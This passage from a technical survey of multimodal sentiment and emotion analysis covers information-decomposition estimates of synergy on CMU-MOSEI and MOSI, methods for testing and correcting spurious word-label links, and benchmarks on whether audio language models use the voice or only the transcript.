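These are three equations with four unknowns, so they need another definition. The usual one considers every way of re-pairing texts with videos that preserves how each modality relates to the label. Let $p$ be the real distribution of texts, videos and labels, and let $\Delta_p$ be all distributions $q$ with $q(t,y) = p(t,y)$ and $q(v,y) = p(v,y)$. Some of these pairings make the two modalities together less informative than others. The least informative one gives

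$$M = \min_{q \in \Delta_p} I_q(T,V;Y)$$

Synergy is whatever the real pairing adds to this minimum, and the other parts follow from the equations:

$$S = I_p(T,V;Y) - M$$

$$U_T = M - I(V;Y), \qquad U_V = M - I(T;Y)$$

$$R = I(T;Y) + I(V;Y) - M$$

Subtracting $S$ from $R$ removes $M$ and leaves a useful check:

$$R - S = I(T;Y) + I(V;Y) - I(T,V;Y)$$

Synergy is therefore larger than redundancy only if text and video together are more informative than the sum of what each provides alone.

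Synergy differs from cross-modal interaction, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a label is positive only if the words are positive and the voice is warm, and each occurs half the time, independently of the other. The words and the voice each provide 0.31 bits of information about the label alone, and 0.81 bits together. The decomposition gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 of synergy. Yet an additive model with a cut-off classifies every case correctly without any cross-modal interaction.

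The same thing can happen with trained models. Liang and colleagues applied the decomposition to predictions from text and audio on CMU-MOSEI and estimated 0.13 bits of synergy for the model that averages two separate outputs, and none for tensor fusion. A high synergy estimate is a reason to look for interactions, but it doesn't prove that a model needs them.

### Conflicting estimates for the same dataset

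For CMU-MOSEI, Liang and colleagues report 0.26 bits of redundancy and 0.04 bits of synergy. By contrast, *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (Ma and Yu, December 2025) reports that synergy dominates for video and text on both CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI.

The 2023 figures are averages over three pairs of modalities, so the estimates for video and text make a better comparison:

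| Study | Dataset and pair | Redundancy | Unique to each modality | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | MOSEI, video and text | 0.30 | 0.70 and 0 | 0 |
| Ma and Yu | MOSEI, video and text | 0.318 | 0.023 and 0.030 | 0.690 |
| Ma and Yu | MOSI, video and text | 1.375 | 0.053 and 0.058 | 4.228 |
| Ma and Yu | MOSI, audio and text | 9.147 | 0.103 and 0.209 | 0.312 |

On MOSEI, the two studies' redundancy estimates are almost the same, but the remaining 0.7 is unique to one modality in the 2023 study and synergistic in the 2025 one. The close match in size may be a coincidence, since the studies used different methods, but they clearly disagree about how much a single modality provides. In the 2023 estimate, one modality alone provides everything that the pair does, while in the 2025 estimate each alone provides about a third of the total.

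The 2023 study's detailed results assign the 0.70 bits to video, but its discussion describes language as the dominant modality. The video and text columns may be switched, since the single-modality baselines strongly favour text. The same doubt applies to the average of 0.49 bits that the paper attributes to language. Switching the columns would not change the synergy estimate for this pair, which is zero.

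Those baselines fit the 2023 pattern better. On MOSEI, BERT's text-only accuracy of 82.2% was half a point below a three-modality model's. Accuracy is a crude measure of information, but if synergy were dominant, and about two thirds of the information appeared only when a model combined text with video, a text-only model should do much worse than that.

### How features and estimators produce the difference

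Both studies analyse vectors that encoders produce, and an encoder can discard information. Ma and Yu train an encoder for each modality together with the rest of their model. With video and text, the model reaches 80.6% accuracy on MOSEI, which is lower than BERT's accuracy with text alone, so its vectors seem to lack some of the information in the text.

A weak text encoder can turn information unique to text into synergy. For example, it might produce a number that mixes a speaker's sentiment with how theatrical the speaker is, while the face shows only the theatricality. The face alone reveals nothing about sentiment, but subtracting the theatricality from the text number gives the sentiment, so this information counts as synergy. A better text encoder might separate sentiment from theatricality without the face, and the same information would then be unique to text.

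Ma and Yu's own results suggest that the encoders matter a great deal. The total information in a modality is the sum of its redundant and unique information. For the text in MOSI, this total is 9.36 when the text is paired with audio but 1.43 when it is paired with video. The transcripts and labels are the same, so the difference must come from the learned vectors or the estimation.

Their estimator also makes the strong assumption that the text vector, the other modality's vector and the transformed label are jointly Gaussian, meaning that together they follow a multidimensional bell curve. Training pushes them towards that shape. This makes the decomposition much easier to calculate, but in a joint Gaussian distribution, the best prediction of the label is a weighted sum of the inputs, which is an additive model. The estimator can therefore represent synergy like the subtraction in the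 theatricality example, but not a face that raises the score for one sentence and lowers it for another.

Ma and Yu attribute the synergy between video and text to facial cues that help disambiguate the words, such as an eye-roll in sarcasm. That may well happen in some clips, but an estimate based on joint Gaussians can't show it.

Some of the estimates also look too large. For audio and video on MOSI, the four parts sum to 9.65. If the variables were jointly Gaussian, that much information would allow predictions with a correlation above 0.999, but the model's correlation on the test clips was 0.149. The estimates may reflect how closely the vectors fit the training data rather than how much the voice and face reveal about new speakers.

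The 2023 estimates may also understate synergy. The method that Liang and colleagues used for MOSEI trains a classifier on both modalities to estimate their total information. They acknowledge that if the classifier misses an interaction, the synergy estimate will be too low. They also tested the method on artificial data where 0.56 bits of information were purely synergistic, and it found only 0.15. In similar tests, its estimates of redundancy and unique information were about half the true values.

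If the same error applied to MOSEI, the average synergy would be about 0.15 bits instead of 0.04. That would still be less than the redundancy, even before correcting the redundancy upwards. But the error on real clips may differ from the error on artificial data, and the zero for video and text would stay zero when multiplied by any factor.

Changing the estimator can matter even more than this. On VQA 2.0, Liang and colleagues obtained a synergy of 4.92 with one method and 0.16 with another. They used only yes-or-no questions, whose answers can carry at most one bit, so 4.92 can't be a literal number of bits. They advise using the estimates to compare the types of information within a dataset, and on VQA both methods ranked synergy highest. For MOSEI, however, the ranking is in dispute.

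When Liang and colleagues' raters judged the MOSEI examples, their agreement was slightly below chance on both the information unique to the first modality (-0.09) and the synergy (-0.07). The raters apparently found it hard to decide whether sentiment was in the words or in the combination of words and delivery, so human judgement doesn't settle the question.

Liang, Ling and colleagues calculated lower and upper limits on synergy using only labels for each modality separately, plus unlabelled pairs. The limits were 0.01 and 0.97 bits for MOSEI, and 0.03 and 0.92 bits for MOSI. This simpler data is compatible with almost no synergy or a great deal of it, so measuring synergy reliably requires clips with labels for the combined modalities.

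With those labels included, they estimated 0.03 bits for MOSEI and 0.24 for MOSI, a large difference for two collections of YouTube monologues. MOSI's small size may partly explain the difference. The method sorts each modality's features into clusters. With 20 clusters per modality, the number used in the other 2023 study, two modalities would have 400 combinations for only 2,199 clips. That is five or six clips per combination on average, so few that chance patterns can easily look like synergy.

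Anyone who relies on such an estimate should calculate it on clips that were not used to train the encoders, and repeat it with a stronger text encoder. If synergy shrinks as the text encoder improves, the video was probably compensating for what the weaker encoder missed. The estimated amount of information in the text should also be consistent with the accuracy of a text-only model and stay the same when the text is paired with video instead of audio.

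## Testing for spurious links between words and labels

The checks so far can't distinguish a model that relies on "great" from one that relies on "movie", which is associated with negative clips in MOSEI only by accident. To distinguish them, we need test clips in which the link between "movie" and negative labels has changed. Sun and colleagues built such a test in 2022, along with a correction called CLUE.

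### Listing the words

An obvious way to find suspicious words is to rank them by the share of their clips that are negative. This puts rare words at the top, because a word that occurs once, in a negative clip, has a share of 100%. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a statistic that also takes frequency into account:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

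Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat{p}$ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word had no link to the label.

Suppose half of all clips are negative. If "movie" occurs in 900 clips and only 60% of them are negative, its $z$ is still 6. A misspelt name that occurs in five clips, all negative, has a $z$ of 2.2. Testing thousands of words will produce some high values by chance, so Gardner and colleagues divide the significance level by the number of words. With 28,000 words and a level of 0.01, $z$ has to be at least about 5, so of these two words only "movie" passes.

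Mild links of this kind affect models. Using SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Gardner and colleagues gave trained language models single-word inputs. Words with a high $z$ for a label raised the predicted probability of that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a low $z$. The words with a high $z$ included ordinary words such as "for" and "there".

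Classes in sentiment data are rarely balanced, so $p_0$ should be the label's share of the whole dataset. It is also safer to count videos than clips, because twenty clips from one angry review that all contain the word "movie" are closer to one observation than to twenty.

The list will also contain "terrible", probably near the top. Gardner and colleagues would count that link as spurious too if the aim is to test understanding, because a competent reader knows that such a word can be negated or used sarcastically and doesn't judge by the word alone. But they accept that a system built only to classify reviews can reasonably use the link. To find only the shortcuts, researchers have to sort the list by hand or with a sentiment lexicon, because $z$ doesn't distinguish words that express sentiment, like "terrible", from words that don't, like "movie".

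The simplest test using such a list is to delete every example that contains a listed word. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) does this for single words and word pairs, then balances the emotion labels. Its method for steering a language model's internal features still raised macro F1 from 0.54 to 0.65, about the same gain as on the unfiltered data, so the listed words don't explain the gain. However, a long list leaves few examples.

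### Building a test set in which the links change

Sun and colleagues rearrange the clips instead. For every word, they calculate how the clips containing it divide between the sentiment classes, once in the main part of the dataset ($\phi_{\text{main}}$) and once in the part set aside for the shifted test ($\phi_{\text{shift}}$). They choose a target difference $\phi_\Delta$ and measure how far the current split is from it:

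$$V = \big\lVert\, |\phi_{\text{main}} - \phi_{\text{shift}}| - |\phi_\Delta| \,\big\rVert_1$$

The outer bars mean that one adds up the gaps over all words and classes. The search for a split with a low $V$ uses simulated annealing:

1. Split the dataset at random and calculate $V$.
2. Swap some randomly chosen samples between the two parts and calculate $V$ again.
3. If $V$ has not risen, keep the swap.
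4. If $V$ has risen by $\delta$, keep the swap anyway with probability $e^{-\delta/\theta}$, where $\theta$ is called the temperature.
5. After a round of swaps, lower the temperature a little and continue.

Keeping some bad swaps early on helps the search leave a split that no single swap would improve. The temperature starts at 0.5 and falls by 1% per round, for 800 rounds. A swap that raises $V$ by 0.5 has a 37% chance of surviving at the start and about 7% after 100 rounds. (The published algorithm lacks the minus sign in the exponent. Taken literally, it would keep every bad swap, so this is presumably a misprint.)

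Sun and colleagues then randomly divide the main part into training, validation and ordinary test sets. MOSEI has 1,830 training videos, 324 validation videos and 330 ordinary test videos, plus 330 in the shifted test set. MOSI has 59, 10 and 12, plus 12 in the shifted set.

The results below are two-class accuracies on MOSEI, with neutral clips counted as non-negative. MAG-BERT and Self-MM are multimodal networks that use BERT for the text. The text-only branch of CLUE receives only GloVe word vectors.

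| Model | Ordinary test | Shifted test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only branch | 80.3% | 65.5% | 14.8 |
| Tensor Fusion Network | 81.6% | 71.2% | 10.4 |
| Self-MM | 83.7% | 74.7% | 9.0 |
| MAG-BERT | 82.8% | 74.6% | 8.2 |
| MAG-BERT with CLUE | 84.6% | 78.3% | 6.3 |

### Why the drop is not all due to shortcuts

MAG-BERT's drop may be smaller than 14.8 points because of its text encoder rather than its access to voice and face, since GloVe is a weaker encoder than BERT. Without results from a text-only BERT model on the same two test sets, we can't tell how much of MAG-BERT's advantage comes from the other modalities.

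The search also changes the links between labels and words that express sentiment. To weaken the link between "terrible" and negative labels, it has to include clips in the shifted set where "terrible" appears but the label is positive. Some of these clips will be negated ("not terrible at all"), some sarcastic and some mislabelled. A model could do worse on them even if it had never learned to link "movie" with a label. Gardner and colleagues would see this as a fair test of understanding, and it may be, but it doesn't measure accidental links alone.

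A difference in class balance is another possible cause. If the shifted set had more negative clips than the training set, nearly every word in it would look more negative, and $V$ could fall a long way without any change specific to particular words. A model that had learned to expect mostly positive clips would then lose accuracy from the change in balance alone. Here too, it would help to know the score from always giving the same answer. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) reports that always answering "negative" scores 61.9% on its benchmark, and it compares trained fusion models only with each other because they inherit the class balance of their training data.

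A cleaner version of the test would keep the class balance and the sentiment lexicon's words fixed, and shift only the other words. Having people label both test sets from the transcripts alone would also help. If their accuracy drops on the shifted set too, its clips are harder to label from text, regardless of what the model has learned.

### Subtracting the text-only effect

CLUE adapts an idea from visual question answering. *Counterfactual VQA* (2020) estimates the effect of the question alone on a model's answer and subtracts it from the full prediction. *Robust Emotion Recognition in Context Debiasing* (2024) uses the same subtraction to remove the effect of the scene around a person, and *Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Based on Causal Reasoning* (2024) uses it to remove the separate effects of a post's text and image.

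In CLUE, text can influence the prediction by two routes. It has a direct route, on which Sun and colleagues expect to find the accidental links, and an indirect route through a multimodal representation that also depends on the voice and face. They build one network for each. A text-only branch gives every class a score $Y_t$, and an ordinary multimodal network, such as MAG-BERT, gives every class a score $Y_m$. For each class, the combined score is

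$$Y_{t,m} = \log \sigma(Y_t + Y_m), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Next, they ask what the prediction would be if the model had received only the text. For this they replace $Y_m$ with a reference value $c$, which is the same for every clip and which the model learns during training. Write $Y_{t,c}$ for the result, and $Y_{0,c}$ for the prediction with no text either. The total effect of the inputs is

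$$\text{TE} = Y_{t,m} - Y_{0,c}$$

and the direct effect of the text is

$$\text{NDE} = Y_{t,c} - Y_{0,c}$$

Subtracting the direct effect from the total removes $Y_{0,c}$ and leaves the indirect effect:

$$\text{TIE} = Y_{t,m} - Y_{t,c} = \log \sigma(Y_t + Y_m) - \log \sigma(Y_t + c)$$

In practice, they multiply the subtracted term by a weight $\tau$, which controls the strength of the correction.

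In an invented clip, someone says "this movie, wow" with a smile. The text branch leans negative because of the word "movie", while the multimodal network leans positive. In this example, $c$ is 0 and $\tau$ is 1.

| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Text score $Y_t$ | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Multimodal score $Y_m$ | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| $\log \sigma(Y_t + Y_m)$ | -0.26 | -0.34 |
| $\log \sigma(Y_t + 0)$ | -0.31 | -0.69 |
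| Difference | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The sum favours negative. After the subtraction, positive wins by 0.35 to 0.05.

The combined score passes through $\log \sigma$, which flattens out as its input grows, so a class that already has a high text score can gain less from the multimodal evidence. Subtracting the text-only version therefore works against whichever class the text branch prefers. If the combined score were a plain sum, the subtraction would only cancel $Y_t$ and leave the multimodal score.

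This can change the result even when both networks make the same prediction. If the text scores stay as in the example but the multimodal scores change to 0.6 for negative and 0.4 for positive, both networks predict negative. The differences, however, are 0.13 for negative and 0.18 for positive, so CLUE predicts positive. Sun and colleagues show a real clip in which both networks lean positive, apparently because of words such as "believe" and "example", but CLUE correctly predicts negative.

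The arithmetic would be the same if the word behind the text score were "terrible", because CLUE has no information about which words are linked to a label only by accident. It relies on the multimodal network, which also receives the transcript, to respond to "terrible" strongly enough that negative still scores highest after the subtraction. If the multimodal scores for such a clip were 0.9 for negative and 0.2 for positive, the scores after subtraction would be 0.17 and 0.10.

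### When to subtract

Sun and colleagues use the combined score $Y_{t,m}$, with nothing subtracted, on the ordinary test and the corrected score only on the shifted test. The 84.6% and 78.3% in the table therefore come from two different prediction rules. To choose the better rule for new recordings, a user would need to know whether their links match those in the training data, or could try both rules on a few hundred labelled clips from the new source. A fairer evaluation would report both rules on both test sets.

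The choice of $\tau$ has a similar problem. An ordinary validation set is little help, because the accidental links still hold there and subtracting them will tend to make results look worse. Sun and colleagues tuned their settings on the ordinary validation set using the model's uncorrected output, which doesn't depend on $\tau$, so it is unclear how they chose its value.

CLUE's improvement on the ordinary test, from 82.8% to 84.6% for MAG-BERT, probably has nothing to do with shortcuts, since switching off the training of the text branch raised the score further, to 85.1%. One likely reason for the improvement is that CLUE was trained to choose a class, while the networks it was compared with were trained to predict a score. The improvement on the shifted test is better evidence that CLUE reduces reliance on shortcuts, because switching off the text branch's training lowered accuracy there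 from 78.3% to 74.4%, about the level of plain MAG-BERT.

On MOSEI, CLUE raised accuracy on the shifted test set by 2.7 to 3.8 points for all three networks tested. That set has 330 videos, or very roughly 2,500 clips, so the standard error of each accuracy is a little under a point. On MOSI, the gains were 1.7 to 2.4 points, but the shifted test set has only 12 videos. Even if those videos supplied 300 independent clips, the standard error would be 2.4 points, so I would put little weight on any ranking of methods based on the MOSI set.

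### Links in the picture and the sound

Features other than words can also go with a label by accident. Sun, Jing and colleagues (2023), in *General Debiasing for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, report that videos with a blue background are more often positive in MOSEI. Of the 35 videos with a white background in MOSI's training set, they count 13 as mostly positive and 22 as mostly negative. They blame the link between white backgrounds and negative labels for a network's wrong answer about a smiling woman in front of a white wall.

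That explanation is doubtful. A split of 22 to 13 is not unusual by chance ($z$ is about 1.5 if both classes are equally common). A network can learn chance patterns in its training data, but this one is weak. The networks also receive hand-crafted video features instead of the picture. If these are the usual measurements of facial muscles, landmarks and gaze, they don't contain the colour of the wall, so the colour could affect predictions only through something related to it, such as the lighting or the identity of the speaker.

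Their correction, called GEAR, uses inverse-probability weighting, which makes biased clips count less in training. The difficulty is finding those clips without a list of biases. For each modality, GEAR trains a "biased" extractor with a loss that concentrates on clips it already predicts well. If the extractor's error on a clip is $e$, the clip's influence on the next training step is multiplied by

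$$\frac{2}{1+\exp(e)}$$

which is 1 for an error of 0 and about 0.1 for an error of 3. The assumption is that networks learn accidental links sooner than real ones, so that this extractor ends up specialising in them. A clip that it predicts accurately then counts as biased. In the main model's loss, the clip gets a weight of $1/(P+1)$, where $P$ is proportional to the main model's own error divided by the smallest error of the three biased extractors. If the main model's error is 0.5 and the smallest biased error is 0.1, $P$ is 5 (with a constant of 1) and the weight is 1/6. With a biased error of 2, the weight is 0.8.

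The weakness of this approach is that a clip can be easy to predict without any spurious link between its words and its label. When someone says "I loved it" with a broad smile, the label is easy to predict because the speaker's feelings are obvious, but GEAR may treat the clip as biased.

For the evaluation, they removed clips from the ordinary test set until each word appeared about equally often in positive and negative clips. They did the same for audio and video after sorting the features into 100 clusters per modality. This is a milder change than in the 2022 test, because it neutralises the links where the earlier test aimed for a large difference from the training set. It also puts CLUE, GEAR and uncorrected networks on the same clips, averaged over three seeds:

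| Model | MOSEI, ordinary | MOSEI, words balanced | MOSI, ordinary | MOSI, words balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAG-BERT | 83.1% | 79.2% | 83.0% | 79.2% |
| Self-MM | 84.7% | 80.5% | 83.0% | 79.2% |
| CLUE | 84.0% | 80.9% | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| GEAR | 84.1% | 81.0% | 83.3% | 80.5% |

On the 2022 version of MOSEI, CLUE improved Self-MM by 3.1 points. Here it is 0.4 points ahead of Self-MM on MOSEI and slightly behind it on MOSI. This fits how the correction works, since going against the text branch helps most when the words suggest the wrong label and less when they are uninformative. GEAR leads CLUE on MOSEI by 0.1 points, or by 1.2 points if neutral clips are left out, and it also does better on the sets with balanced audio or video clusters.

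### Correcting a trained model without retraining it

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Debiasing via Bias Purification*, correct a finished model by running it three times per clip. Their method, MCIS, obtains

- $F(m)$, the usual prediction;
- $F(\hat{m})$, the prediction when the average features of the training set replace all the inputs, which is meant to capture label bias (a preference for the more common label);
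- $F(\tilde{m})$, the prediction from "context words" alone, with the main content words masked and the audio and video set to zero, which is meant to capture context bias.

The corrected prediction is

$$F(m) - \hat{\lambda}F(\hat{m}) - \tilde{\lambda}F(\tilde{m})$$

with the two weights chosen on validation clips. If the three predictions are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and the weights are 0.5 and 0.4, the result is $0.3 - 0.2 - 0.2 = -0.1$, and the clip changes from positive to negative.

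The label-bias term is the same for every clip, so subtracting it only moves the cut-off between positive and negative. A natural baseline would be to tune that cut-off directly on the validation clips. MCIS searches for weights from -2 to 2, so it can also add a "bias" instead of subtracting it if this raises the validation score.

Subtracting context bias has the same problem as the list of suspicious words. Yang and colleagues define context words as stop words and some adjectives, and one of their examples includes both "very" and "good". Subtracting the effect of "good" removes information about sentiment along with any accidental link between the word and the label.

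MCIS raised performance by an average of about 1.2 points on MOSI and 1.6 on MOSEI across five networks, a useful gain for a method that needs no training. But these are ordinary test sets, on which accidental links from the training data mostly still hold. A correction that removed only those links should help little there and might reduce accuracy. The gains could come from better calibration, and checking this would require a shifted test set, where the links no longer hold. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) applied text-based corrections such as MCIS to sarcasm and sentiment tasks with images, where it also tested large multimodal models, and found that the corrections brought only slight improvements.

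### Learning features that should not depend on context

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention*, found similar links in MOSI, where "also" tends to occur in positive clips and "even" in negative ones. Their method, MMCI, is based on backdoor adjustment, a formula from causal inference:

$$P(Y \mid do(M)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid M, z)\,P(z)$$

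$M$ is the evidence that ought to matter, $z$ is an irrelevant context that may accompany it, and $do(M)$ means setting $M$ independently of the context. Suppose that smiling speakers are positive 60% of the time in front of a white wall and 90% of the time elsewhere. If 10% of the smiling clips have a white wall, 87% of smiling clips are positive. If 40% of all clips have one, the adjusted figure is $0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 78\%$, because the adjustment weights each context by its share of all clips.

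Real datasets don't label such contexts, so MMCI approximates them. It divides the connections between words, sounds and video frames into a "causal" and a "shortcut" share. A training penalty discourages the shortcut branch from predicting the label. The model then combines each clip's causal features with shortcut features from other clips and is trained to make the same prediction each time. At test time it uses only the causal branch, so unlike CLUE, it applies the same prediction rule to every test set.

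On the shifted version of MOSI, MMCI reaches 81.2%, against 79.5% for ITHP, a network without such a correction. This is the most informative comparison in the paper because both use the text encoder DeBERTa. MMCI leads by 1.3 points on the standard test, so the shift widens its lead by only 0.4 points, on a test set of 12 videos. The uncorrected ITHP also beats the 78.8% that the paper lists for CLUE, which suggests that a newer text encoder can help as much as a correction. The paper's figure of 80.5% for GEAR isn't comparable, because it comes from GEAR's own, milder test set.

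Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the shifted set mainly tests links between words and sentiment. They therefore also trained models on MOSI and tested them on MOSEI, and vice versa. MMCI beat the recent causal method SuCI by 0.9 and 1.3 points in these tests. The shift between the two datasets occurs naturally, so no search algorithm has selected odd clips. But both datasets consist of YouTube monologues, and a model could still score well by relying on an accidental link that they share.

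Mai and Han (2026), in *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning*, object that many earlier corrections assume a particular kind of bias. They instead look for features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. Since the datasets don't record environments, Mai and Han simulate them by adding different amounts of noise to the features. This may not address the original problem, because noise makes "movie" harder to detect without changing how often the word occurs in positive clips.

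### A sarcasm test built from edited posts

A test built by rearranging existing clips can only cover what those clips contain. Research on sarcasm in posts that combine text and an image has also used edited examples. In *Debiasing Multimodal Sarcasm Detection with Contrastive Learning*, Jia, Xie and Jing (2023) tested models on data with a different word distribution from the training data, and trained their own model, DMSD-CL, on rewritten examples. In *Multi-View Incongruity Learning for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2024) edited the test posts.

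Guo and colleagues took 1,000 random posts from the sarcasm dataset MMSD and changed them in several ways. They reversed the sentiment of the text, replaced things it mentions with things in the image, swapped images between posts, wrote new sarcastic text for an image, or removed the text or image altogether. In one example, the original text calls getting up at 3:30 am "so rewarding", and the edited text calls it frustrating. The edit removes the sarcasm, but the network MILNet still classifies the post as sarcastic.

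The resulting test set, SPMSD, has 573 sarcastic and 427 non-sarcastic items.

| Model | Inputs | MMSD | SPMSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | None | 60.2% | 57.3% |
| RoBERTa | Text | 85.5% | 51.3% |
| MILNet | Text and image | 89.5% | 56.2% |
| DMSD-CL | Text and image | 89.0% | 60.6% |
| MICL | Text and image | 92.1% | 68.7% |
| ChatGPT-4, not trained on MMSD | Text and image | 76.1% | 70.2% |

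RoBERTa and MILNet do worse than they would by always giving the same answer. One possible reason is that Guo and colleagues drew the posts from all of MMSD. If some came from the training data, a model may have memorised the original post with the opposite label.

ChatGPT-4 falls by only 6 points. It was not trained on MMSD's labels, so it had less opportunity to learn which words accompany sarcasm in that dataset. Its lead over MICL, the model Guo and colleagues propose, is too small to be meaningful with only 1,000 items.

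MICL's own result depends heavily on additions to its training data. Guo and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the training texts, sometimes reversing the sarcasm, and swapped or regenerated images. These additions raise MICL's score on SPMSD from 56.9% to 68.7% and MILNet's by 9.2 points. Some of the edits resemble those used to build the test set, so the models may partly have learned to handle edited posts.

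SPMSD also changes several things at once. A model can fail on a post without an image because its training data included none, and on a rewritten post because it relied on the wrong words. Separate scores for each type of edit would show which weakness caused the failures. The posts in which only the wording changed would come closest to testing the links between words and labels.

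## Testing speech models when the words and the voice disagree

Rewriting a post shows whether a model associates particular words with a label. With speech, researchers can also keep the words the same and change the speaker's delivery. If a model's answers don't change with the delivery, it isn't using the voice on those clips, however well it scores on ordinary ones.

### Four kinds of clip

A full test of this type has four parts:

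1. Neutral sentences in emotional voices. Actors say a fixed sentence such as "Kids are talking by the door" in an angry voice, a sad voice and so on. The words don't help, so anything above guessing has to come from the voice.
2. Matched clips, in which the words and the voice express the same emotion and either would be enough.
3. Mismatched clips, in which they express different emotions.
4. Sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs.

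A model that processes only the words would answer "neutral" when the words are neutral, do well when the words and voice match, give the emotion of the words when they don't match, and have no basis for an answer when there are no words. Mismatched clips need two labels, one for the words and one for the voice, to distinguish a model that follows the words from one that guesses.

The prompt should also specify whether the model should judge the tone or the speaker's feelings overall, because "I'm so sad" in a cheerful voice could reasonably be labelled either happy or sad. People should take the same test, since actors and speech synthesisers don't always convey the emotion they aim for.

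### LISTEN

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, assembled all four kinds from existing recordings. Their test, LISTEN, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions:

- 3,428 on neutral sentences, from five collections of acted speech.
- 3,155 on matched clips, from IEMOCAP, MELD, CMU-MOSEI and two other datasets.
- 381 on mismatched clips, from MUStARD++, an extension of the sarcasm dataset MUStARD with separate labels for the emotion in the words and the speaker's real emotion.
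- 975 on wordless sounds, from IEMOCAP.

For the first three kinds, a model receives the transcript, the recording or both. The six models all date from 2025, and one accepts only text.

LISTEN has three baselines. The uniform guess picks an answer at random, and the majority guess always gives the most common label. The third is the score that a model would get, on average, if someone shuffled its answers among the clips:

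$$\sum_i p_i q_i$$

$p_i$ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of clips with that label. If 70% of clips are neutral and 30% angry, and a model answers "neutral" 80% of the time and "anger" 20%, its shuffled answers would score $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$. A real score of 62% would show no connection between its answers and the clips.

| Accuracy (%) | Neutral sentences, audio | Neutral sentences, audio and transcript | Mismatched, audio | Mismatched, audio and transcript | Wordless sounds |
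|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Majority guess | 16.9 | 16.9 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 41.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 | 25.3 | 37.4 | 39.1 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 | 19.8 | 38.5 | 39.1 | 22.7 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 22.7 |

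Given only the transcripts of the neutral sentences, these five models score between 81% and 97%. These scores are little evidence of an advantage for text, because the correct answer to every question is "neutral" and a program that always printed "neutral" would get 100%. Shuffling Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers would leave its score at 96.6%. Its fall to 34.9% with audio doesn't measure text reliance either, because the correct answers are different. It is more useful to compare 34.9% with the 16.9% scored by always guessing the most common answer, which shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro does get some emotion from the voice.

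Adding the transcript should give almost nothing new to a model that understands speech, because the recording already contains the words. Yet Qwen2.5-Omni's score falls from 34.0% to 19.8% when the transcript is added. On angry clips, it answers "anger" 38% of the time from audio alone and 11% with the transcript, while its "neutral" answers rise from 48% to 76%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "anger" answers instead rise from 40% to 54% with the transcript.

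Some of Qwen2.5-Omni's fall may come from the questions, since the audio-only ones mostly ask about the voice, while many of those used with both inputs ask the model to consider the words as well. But *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) describes a similar pattern outside emotion. When written text contradicts what a speaker says, audio language models tend to follow the text, even when prompted to follow the audio. Anyone building on such a model should at least try leaving the transcript out of the prompt.

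On the mismatched clips, the best score is 42.6%, only 3.6 points above what a program would get by always giving the most common answer. The standard error would be 2.5 points even if all 381 questions concerned separate clips, so no model clearly beats that program. However, the models had no way of knowing which answer was most common, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers would score only 23.3% if they were shuffled among the questions, so they do follow the labels to some extent.

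With audio present, the models label a large share of the clips whose words and voice disagree as ridicule or frustration, whatever the speaker's actual emotion. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models notice the conflict but can't tell which emotion lies behind it. That may be right, but the models could also be noticing sarcasm in the words. One speaker praises a party and adds that hearing about it "never gets old", which most readers would take as sarcastic without hearing it. LISTEN can't separate the two explanations, because it scores the text-only answers against the emotion in the words ("excitement" in this case). Scoring them against the speaker's actual emotion would show how well the models can infer it from the words alone.

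Scores on wordless sounds are 15.7% to 22.7%, a little above the uniform guess and well below the majority guess. Some of these questions are odd. One asks about "the literal meaning of this statement" when the clip contains only laughter. The clip's label is "excitement", and LISTEN counts the answer "happiness" as wrong. IEMOCAP's annotators also had the video and the preceding conversation, which the models lack. LISTEN has no human scores, so it is unclear how well anyone could label these sounds in isolation.

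### Recording each sentence twice

LISTEN's matched and mismatched clips come from different datasets, with different speakers and answer options, so a gap between them needn't be due to the conflict. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HumDial-EIBench*, avoided this by having people record each sentence in two ways, once in a voice that fits the words and once in a voice that contradicts them. The model chooses between four answers, one of which takes the words literally. These are the results for five of the eight models, all from 2024 or 2025:

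| Accuracy (%) | Chinese, matched | Chinese, mismatched | English, matched | English, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 88 | 22 | 86 | 32 |
| Kimi-Audio | 80 | 48 | 80 | 38 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 70 | 34 | 68 | 46 |
| Doubao-realtime | 74 | 54 | 64 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 50 | 70 | 62 |

Qwen2.5-Omni has the highest matched scores of all eight models in both languages, so it would have come first on a test made up only of matched clips. But its mismatched scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that read only the transcript would produce much the same pattern.

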